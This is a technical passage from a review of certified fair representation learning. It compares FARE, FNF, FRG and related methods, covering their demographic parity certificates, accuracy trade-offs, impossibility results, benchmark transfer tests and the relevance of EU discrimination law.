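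Training the tree minimises this quantity, averaged over the leaves and weighted by their size. For example, one leaf might have 80% positive labels and equal numbers from both groups, while another has 95% positive labels but an 80–20 split between the groups. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.14, so the second is better because its labels are more uniform. At $\gamma = 0.85$ the scores are 0.05 and 0.17, so the first is better.

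The second term still favors fair splits when one group is larger than the other. $Gini_s$ is highest at 50–50, while a fair cell should match the population, for example with 65% from one group and 35% from the other. But the group shares in two new leaves have to average out to those of the leaf they came from. Because Gini impurity is concave, its average over the new leaves is highest when both keep the old shares. In tests on subsets of the California data with up to 90% of people in one group, results worsened only slightly, and only at low accuracy.

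If the tree could separate only one category at a time, it would use up many leaves on a categorical feature such as occupation. FARE instead orders the categories and splits the list at a single point. An ordinary tree orders them by their share of positive labels, which is provably optimal at $\gamma = 0$. FARE also tries orderings that account for each category's share of the sensitive group, though without a proof that these are optimal.

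A tree with more leaves preserves more detail, which helps accuracy but weakens the certificate in two ways. Splitting a cell can raise the true $\Delta$ but never lower it. It also leaves fewer people in each cell, which widens the intervals. With three cells, the upper limit for an evenly split cell is about 0.52 if the cell has 3,000 validation records, but above 0.6 if it has 100.

Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of leaves under three groups of settings, which they called fair, balanced and accurate. The settings also differed in minimum leaf size and the share of training data set aside for validation.

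| Setting | Maximum leaves | Accuracy | Measured distance | Certificate $T^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair ($\gamma = 0.999$) | 3 | 0.735 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fair | 50 | 0.777 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced ($\gamma = 0.85$) | 3 | 0.786 | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 0.805 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accurate ($\gamma = 0.3$) | 3 | 0.786 | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accurate | 50 | 0.812 | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The distance measured for one downstream classifier predicts the certificate $T^*$ poorly. In the accurate setting, this distance fell as the number of leaves rose from 3 to 50, while $T^*$ more than doubled. Switching from the 50-leaf balanced tree to the 50-leaf accurate one added the last 0.7 points of accuracy and raised the certificate from 0.191 to 0.303.

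### Results on census and health data

The main experiments used ACSIncome, a US census data set in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and the sensitive attribute is sex. One version covered California, with about 166,000 training records, and another the whole country, with 1.4 million. The third data set, Health, had the same task and age groups as in the FNF experiments. For each method, Jovanović and colleagues produced many representations with different settings, trained a small neural network five times on each, and recorded the average accuracy and the largest demographic parity distance.

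FARE's trade-off between accuracy and measured fairness was at least as good as that of the earlier methods, including FNF. Its certificates were often about as low as the distances measured for single classifiers under other methods. The certificates were tighter on the national data than on the California data, as one would expect, since the national data has more records.

Because FARE restricts the encoder, the best classifier on its representations was up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the original data. Doubling the national data by adding a second year did not change the gap, which suggests that a tree with a limited number of leaves loses detail however much data it has. Kozdoba and colleagues proved that an optimal representation would not have to merge records from the same group, but FARE merges thousands because it needs large cells to count reliably.

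To test the certificates, the researchers took a Health representation with a certificate of 39.1%, on which the neural network had an accuracy of 79.3% and a demographic parity distance of 26.2%. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, including logistic regression, random forests, decision trees and larger neural networks. They trained half to predict the health label and the other half to predict the age group, to make those classifiers as discriminatory as possible. All 24 had a demographic parity distance below 39.1%, but some of those trained only for accuracy were more unfair than the original network.

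Such a test is more informative for FARE than for a method with a neural encoder. A discriminatory classifier only has to learn which group is over-represented in each of a limited number of cells, and a decision tree can do that almost perfectly. This leaves much less room for an untried classifier to do better.

FARE was also fast, taking 3 seconds on the California data with a single processor core. FNF took 19 minutes and also used a graphics card. The other three methods in that comparison took between 23 and 57 minutes.

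### Choosing the lowest of many certificates

The 95% confidence applies to one encoder, certified once. In practice, producers will train many encoders with different settings and compare their certificates, as Jovanović and colleagues did to draw their trade-off curves, allowing a 5% chance of error for each certificate. If a producer then releases the encoder with the lowest $T^*$, does the 95% still hold?

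A certificate's stated confidence level does not strictly hold if the certificate was chosen for being the lowest of several, because that choice favours encoders whose validation and test samples happened to look fairer than the population. If each of 100 certificates had an independent 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one was too low would be 99.4%, and the lowest would be especially likely to be too low.

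The real risk is probably far smaller, because FARE adds up worst cases from three separate steps. In the A, B, C example with 10,000 people per split, $T^*$ would be wrong only if it came out 0.09 lower than usual, which is many times its normal sampling variation. A producer who wants the full guarantee can restore it by dividing the permitted error by the number of encoders, provided the list of settings is fixed in advance. For 100 encoders, this raises the certificate in the example from 0.39 to about 0.43. Alternatively, the producer can choose an encoder using the training data alone and certify only that one. Jovanović and colleagues correct for multiple pairs of groups by dividing the error in this way, but do not discuss doing so for multiple encoders.

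### Fixing the threshold in advance

Luo and colleagues' method, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), takes selection into account. The user sets the threshold and confidence level in advance, and FRG proposes one encoder and tests it once on held-out data. If the encoder fails, FRG returns "No Solution Found" and does not try another, because repeated testing would undermine the confidence level. A user who kept changing the settings and rerunning FRG on the same data until an encoder passed would also undermine it.

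The encoder is a neural network that compresses each record, including the sensitive attribute, so that a second network can reconstruct it. Training also keeps an adversary's estimated success below the threshold. To test the encoder, FRG pairs held-out people from the two groups and takes the difference between a separately trained adversary's outputs for each pair. It then uses Student's t-test to compute a confidence interval for the average difference. The encoder passes if the whole interval lies within the threshold.

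FRG estimates the encoder's chance of passing from the same data it trains the encoder on, so the estimate tends to be too high. To compensate, FRG inflates the estimated bound during training. On the Adult data, with a threshold of 0.035 and 99% confidence, no run passed without inflation. When Luo and colleagues doubled the bound, every run passed, but the classifiers' AUC was only 0.59, and it fell to 0.50 with slightly more inflation. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is pure guessing.

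Luo and colleagues compared FRG with FARE and five other methods on Adult, Health and California census data, training each method on 20 random training sets per threshold. FRG and FARE both kept the distance below the threshold in at least 90% of runs, which was the confidence level the researchers had set, while most of the other methods did not. FRG usually had a higher AUC than FARE, especially at low thresholds. FARE's certificates were often several times the desired threshold, and its settings produced only a few distinct certificates, so the same certificate had to be used for several thresholds.

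Part of FRG's advantage comes from weaker guarantees. Its t-test assumes that averages are approximately normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such assumption, but Luo and colleagues rejected it as too conservative. More importantly, the proof requires an optimal adversary, while FRG uses a trained one. In the A, B, C example with 10,000 held-out people and 95% confidence, the best adversary would give a bound of about 0.32, below FARE's 0.39. But an adversary that can only recognise B would give a bound of about 0.02, far below the true $\Delta$ of 0.30.

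An earlier version of FRG, described in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), did not need an optimal adversary. It limited the mutual information between the representation and the sensitive attribute, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.2 on Adult, the researchers had to keep an upper bound on the mutual information below 0.0044. Representations that met this limit had distances close to zero and were of little use for prediction. The researchers then loosened the limit with estimated corrections, which improved accuracy but gave up the formal guarantee.

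A producer can also use FARE with a threshold fixed in advance, by certifying one encoder and releasing it only if $T^*$ is low enough. However, FARE has no way to train towards that threshold.

### Later work on trees and fair features

Researchers have applied a similar tree design to privacy. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) uses a "Privacy-aware Tree" to make each person's record less detailed while keeping it useful for prediction. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimization, describes a method of this kind with a joint Gini objective inspired by fair representation learning. The privacy work measures risk by running attacks, so it provides no certificate like FARE's.

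*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) lists FARE among methods for learning fair features and proves a limit that applies to all of them, though it does not test FARE. The informativeness of any yes-or-no classifier can be measured as its rate of positive predictions when the true outcome is positive minus its rate when the true outcome is negative. If the groups differ in how often the true outcome is positive, this measure multiplied by that difference cannot exceed the demographic parity distance plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps between the groups.

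For example, if 50% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, and a classifier approves 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would not in each group, the product is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The error-rate gaps are zero, so the demographic parity distance must be at least 0.1. A FARE certificate of 0.05 would rule this classifier out. A lender could use an equally informative classifier, but its error rates would have to differ between the groups by at least 0.05.

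## What a fairness certificate does not cover

A FARE certificate applies only to the population the producer sampled and to classifiers that use only the representation $z$. The summary "any downstream classifier is fair" omits both conditions and treats demographic parity as the only measure of fairness. A representation with an excellent certificate can also be useless for prediction.

### When the population changes

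Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, call the attempt to guarantee fairness across tasks "basically a futile effort". Their first proof concerns demographic parity. If a classifier does not give everyone the same answer, some people in one group get one answer and some in the other group get the opposite one. In a population of only those people, the demographic parity distance is 1. Any representation that allows a non-constant classifier therefore fails completely for some population.

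For example, the encoder in the previous section that merges A and C has a $\Delta$ of 0. Suppose a new loan attracts only high and low earners from group 0 and only middle earners from group 1. A lender who approves everyone in the merged cell then approves all of group 0 and none of group 1.

The proof allows any population, however extreme. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable when the distribution is fixed and the producer has access to it, but they doubt that these conditions are often met, because applicants differ between universities, degree programmes, bank branches and years.

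Demographic parity compares approval rates within groups, so $\Delta$ can change when the mix of records within a group changes, but not when only the groups' relative sizes change. One of their examples is therefore less of a problem than they suggest. They imagine a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second.

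Such a change has a limited effect on $\Delta$. By the same reasoning as in FNF's Theorem 5.5, if each group's distribution moves by at most $\eta/2$ in total variation distance, $\Delta$ rises by at most $\eta$. In the original A, B, C example, if group 1's probabilities shift from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, $\Delta$ rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A producer who uses FARE can also keep the encoder and repeat the count on a sample from the new population, if the sample records people's groups.

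A certificate for a whole population does not cover parts of that population either. Suppose that in the north everyone in group 0 is in cell A and everyone in group 1 is in cell C, while in the south the cells are swapped. If the regions are equally large, the national $\Delta$ is 0, but a lender who operates only in the north can separate the groups perfectly.

Jovanović and colleagues tested a mild shift in the data by training FARE on California census data from 2015 and evaluating it on data from 2016. In a second test, they trained the encoder on one part of the national data, deleted up to 10% of the feature values in the other part at random, and filled the gaps with the mean or the most common category. They then trained classifiers and computed certificates on the filled-in data. They report some degradation in both tests and leave a closer study to later work.

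Neither test is severe, because one year changes a state's population only slightly and answers in real records are rarely missing at random. If one group leaves a question blank more often, filling the gaps with the most common answer moves more of that group into the same cells, which can raise $\Delta$.

### When the consumer has other data

The certificate does not apply to a consumer who combines $z$ with other information. In the simplest case, a bank already knows its customers' sex and can add that column back.

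The extra data can reveal a person's group when combined with the representation, even if it reveals nothing about the group by itself. Suppose each record contains two yes-or-no facts, and half of each group has a "yes" for each fact. In group 0 the two answers always match, and in group 1 they always differ. A representation that contains only one of the facts has a $\Delta$ of 0, but anyone who has both facts can identify every person's group. Lechner and colleagues prove in general that two features can each be perfectly fair alone but completely unfair together. They also prove that adding a feature never lowers the worst-case unfairness.

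If the outside data are independent of $z$ within each group, the statistical distance between the groups for the combined data is at most the sum of the distances for $z$ and the outside data. For example, if the representation has a $\Delta$ of 0.1 and the outside data have a $\Delta$ of 0.2, the combined distance is at most 0.3. The producer usually cannot check this independence without seeing the outside data.

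The guarantee still holds if a classifier uses new features computed from $z$ alone, because the classifier is still a function of $z$. The guarantee is therefore more useful to a company that controls what data its teams receive than to a credit bureau whose clients can combine $z$ with their own records. If a company knows which extra columns its teams will use, it can encode them with the rest of the data.

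### One metric for every task, or one task for another metric

A demographic parity certificate holds for every task, but a certificate for equalized odds or equal opportunity covers only the task whose labels the producer had. Jovanović and colleagues found that their certificates for these two criteria on the Health data became looser as accuracy rose, especially for equalized odds.

Lechner and colleagues show why a representation usually can't satisfy equalized odds for several tasks at once, even if its producer has labels for all of them. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions of who will repay a loan and who will stay with the bank for a year. A lender could then grant loans to the people predicted to stay. For equalized odds to hold, people who repay must be equally likely to stay with the bank whichever group they belong to, and so must people who default. Since the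 lender could also use repayment to predict staying, people who stay must be equally likely to repay in both groups, and so must people who leave. All these conditions can hold only if the groups have the same repayment rate and the same rate of staying.

If either rate differs between the groups, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and guarantee equalized odds for both. The exception is tasks that simply reverse each other, such as predicting repayment and predicting default. The theorem concerns perfect accuracy and exact fairness, so it does not rule out compromises.

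Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) defend such compromises in *Fair Representation*. They prove that a perfectly fair and perfectly predictive representation satisfies seven group fairness criteria exactly, but that one exists only when the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the true outcome is positive equally often in both. When base rates differ, they argue, the criteria themselves conflict, but a fair representation can still satisfy all of them approximately. However, Jovanović and colleagues point out that the guarantees Shen and colleagues report are not strict, because they estimate the distance between the groups without accounting for estimation error.

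### The accuracy cost of unequal base rates

Demographic parity also limits accuracy when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this in a few lines. For group $s$, let $b_s$ be the base rate, $r_s$ the rate of positive predictions and $e_s$ the error rate. If 70% of a group would repay and a lender approves 50%, the lender must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. In general, $|b_s - r_s| \le e_s$. The difference in base rates can then be split into three steps:

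$$|b_0-b_1| \le |b_0-r_0| + |r_0-r_1| + |r_1-b_1| \le e_0 + \Delta_{DP}(g) + e_1.$$

Rearranging gives

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |b_0-b_1| - \Delta_{DP}(g).$$

Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. With a certificate of $T^*$, the sum is at least $|b_0-b_1| - T^*$. This bound applies to every method, including methods that do not use representations.

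In the Crime training data, 71.3% of one group of communities and 17.8% of the other have a positive label. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 53.5 percentage points. Balunović and colleagues report the following results for FNF on this data set. The last column applies the inequality above, treating each $\Delta$ as the largest distance a classifier could have.

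| $\Delta$ | Accuracy | Smallest possible sum of the groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.305 |

As the inequality would suggest, accuracy did not fall until $\Delta$ was close to the difference in base rates. At a $\Delta$ of 0.23, the two error rates must average at least 15%, while FNF's overall error was 31%. The difference in base rates may therefore not account for the whole loss. But the classifier's own demographic parity distance may have been below 0.23, which would raise the minimum. Some error was also unavoidable because the features do not predict crime perfectly.

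Balunović and colleagues reply that the labels are biased. Police record more crimes in neighbourhoods that they patrol more, so part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. If so, some predictions counted as errors merely differ from a biased record. The inequality cannot distinguish these from real mistakes, and neither method is designed to.

Another response is to choose a criterion that a perfect classifier can meet. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, suggest accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in both groups. Zhao and Gordon show that fair representations help achieve accuracy parity if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar. But checking it requires the true outcomes, so a producer who switched to it would lose the guarantee for unknown tasks.

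### Fair but useless

An encoder that gives everyone the same $z$ has a $\Delta$ of 0, but no consumer can predict anything from that $z$. Readers of a certificate therefore also need evidence of what the representation can still predict, including on transfer tasks, which the encoder was not trained for.

To test transfer on the Health data, Balunović and colleagues trained FNF to predict the index of serious illness, then used the representation to predict which group of medical conditions a patient belonged to. They had removed the condition group from the input. The encoder reduced $\Delta$ from 0.99 to 0.31. Accuracy stayed at 73.8% for the condition group MSC2a3 and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for METAB3. They attribute the retained accuracy to invertibility, since each encoder preserves all the information in the records it receives.

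Jovanović and colleagues ran a broader comparison on five condition groups. For each method and task, they looked for the most accurate classifier with a measured demographic parity distance of at most 0.20 or 0.05. The table shows four of these groups. The second column, from Pouget and colleagues, gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer on the same health data.

| Condition group | Always the more common answer | FARE at 0.20 ($T^*$) | FARE at 0.05 ($T^*$) | FNF at 0.20 | FNF at 0.05 |
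|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMENT | 71.4% | 73.2% (0.72) | 72.1% (0.43) | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 74.4% (0.55) | 69.5% (0.12) | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 69.8% (0.48) | 66.1% (0.12) | 75.0% | none found |
| MSC2a3 | 61.9% | 67.4% (0.48) | 63.0% (0.12) | 73.0% | none found |

FARE could always reach the required distance, but where its certificate was as low as 0.12, its classifiers were only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than always giving the same answer. Its more accurate classifiers had certificates of about 0.5 or higher. On NEUMENT, for example, the chosen classifier had a distance of at most 0.20, but the certificate guaranteed only a distance of at most 0.72 for other classifiers on the same representation.

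The comparison also gives every method an advantage, because the researchers could pick a different representation for each task. A producer who does not know the tasks has to release one representation for all of them.

### TransFair

Pouget and colleagues argue that most research on fair representations evaluates them in the wrong way. Researchers usually train an encoder with the labels of one task, the proxy task, and judge it by accuracy and fairness on that same task. Suppose a classifier $g$ scores well on a representation $z$. Replacing $z$ with the single value $g(z)$ gives the same score, although it discards all other information in the records. Only four classifiers are possible on a yes-or-no value, so its fairness is also easy to check. By this measure, the ideal representation is thus a finished prediction, which is of little use to a team with a different task.

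Their benchmark, TransFair, adds four transfer tasks to each of two data sets. They chose the tasks by four criteria:

- The data set is large enough to train and test modern models, and it has at least one task besides the proxy task.
- A classifier trained on the original data has a demographic parity distance between 0.05 and 0.5, so that there is some unfairness to remove but not so much that removing it destroys accuracy.
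- The tasks range from closely related to the proxy task to almost unrelated. The researchers measure this by how often the two labels agree, taking 50% to mean independence. (Strictly, this is right only if at least one of the labels is evenly split.)
- An ordinary classifier is right 70–90% of the time and beats the most common answer by more than 5 points.

The sensitive attributes are the same as in the FARE experiments, and the proxy tasks are the main tasks from those experiments. The first data set contains 183,896 people from the California census data. Its transfer tasks concern earnings and employment, and their labels agree with the proxy label for 54.5% to 86.3% of people. The second data set contains 218,415 health records. Its transfer tasks are the four condition groups in the table above, and their labels agree with the proxy label for 50% to 70.3% of records.

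The researchers trained FARE, FNF and three other methods on the proxy labels, then trained a small neural network on each representation for every task. All five methods did reasonably well on tasks close to the proxy task and clearly worse on the others. FARE seemed the best overall on the proxy tasks, but a method called sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on some transfer tasks. FARE achieved a reasonable trade-off on each of the difficult tasks when trained with that task's own labels, so those tasks were not impossible.

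On some of the health tasks, classifiers trained on supposedly fair representations had higher demographic parity distances than classifiers trained on the original data. This is consistent with FARE's certificates, which limit the distance of the worst possible classifier. On the original health records, that classifier has a distance of almost 1, but an ordinary classifier's distance is far lower. Encoding may lower the worst case, but it also removes detail, so an ordinary classifier may rely more heavily on whatever still correlates with age.

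Pouget and colleagues also tried a version of FARE that does not use labels. It makes the records in each leaf similar, measured by their squared distance from the leaf's average, rather than making their outcomes uniform. This improved results on tasks far from the proxy task and worsened them on tasks close to it. The researchers let these trees have up to 12,800 leaves, but they generally could not compute a certificate for trees with more than 200.

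The benchmark covers only two data sets, one fairness metric and one type of downstream classifier, and it does not test worst-case unfairness. Its results show that low unfairness on a proxy task poorly predicts unfairness on other tasks, which is the main argument for a certificate.

### Giving up on unknown tasks

By contrast, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that protecting every possible task removes too much information, and that a producer who knows the task should fit the data to it.

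The argument uses the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, the highest correlation that any function of the data can have with any function of the sensitive attribute. This correlation is never higher for a prediction computed from the data than for the data itself. Reducing it for the whole data set therefore restricts predictions more than necessary if only one kind of prediction matters.

Their method trains a neural network to alter the records, and sometimes the labels, by a limited amount. It penalises dependence between the sensitive attribute and the predictions of the producer's own model, which is trained on the altered data. Consumers then train other models on those data. In tests on one income data set and two census data sets with five types of downstream model, the method generally balanced accuracy and fairness slightly better than four other ways of altering data. Building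 fairness directly into each model worked slightly better still. The tests did not include FNF or FARE.

Sohn and colleagues prove that consumers' models also become fairer, but their proof requires three conditions that FARE does not. The producer's family of models must include the consumer's, the models' outputs must not change too sharply between similar records, and both models must predict the altered labels well enough. Tree-based models may break the second condition. Sohn and colleagues write that their approach protects fairness regardless of the user's ethics, but the proof assumes that the consumer is trying to predict the intended outcome, so it does not cover a consumer who trains a model to recover the sensitive attribute.

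The choice between a general certificate and a task-specific proof therefore depends on what the producer knows about the tasks and consumers. The task-specific proof does not apply if the tasks are unknown or a consumer may discriminate on purpose. A general certificate reduces accuracy to provide unnecessary protection when there is only one task and the consumers are honest.

### What the law asks for

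Both papers give regulation as a reason for certificates, citing the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law and US Federal Trade Commission guidance from the same year. "Fair Normalizing Flows" says the emerging rules hold any entity that cannot guarantee non-discrimination accountable for the data it produces. "FARE" says regulators demand fair predictions from those who deploy models, and that failing to guarantee fairness may lead to fines.

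The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not set a maximum demographic parity distance or require a mathematical guarantee. A certificate could help a provider document these measures, but it would not establish compliance.

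A bound on the difference in approval rates also cannot establish whether a lender complies with European discrimination law. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A certificate limits the size of the difference between groups, but whether a difference of that size is a particular disadvantage depends on the case, and whether the rule is justified depends on its purpose and the alternatives. A court could therefore rule against a lender with a low $T^*$ or in favor of one with a large gap in approval rates.
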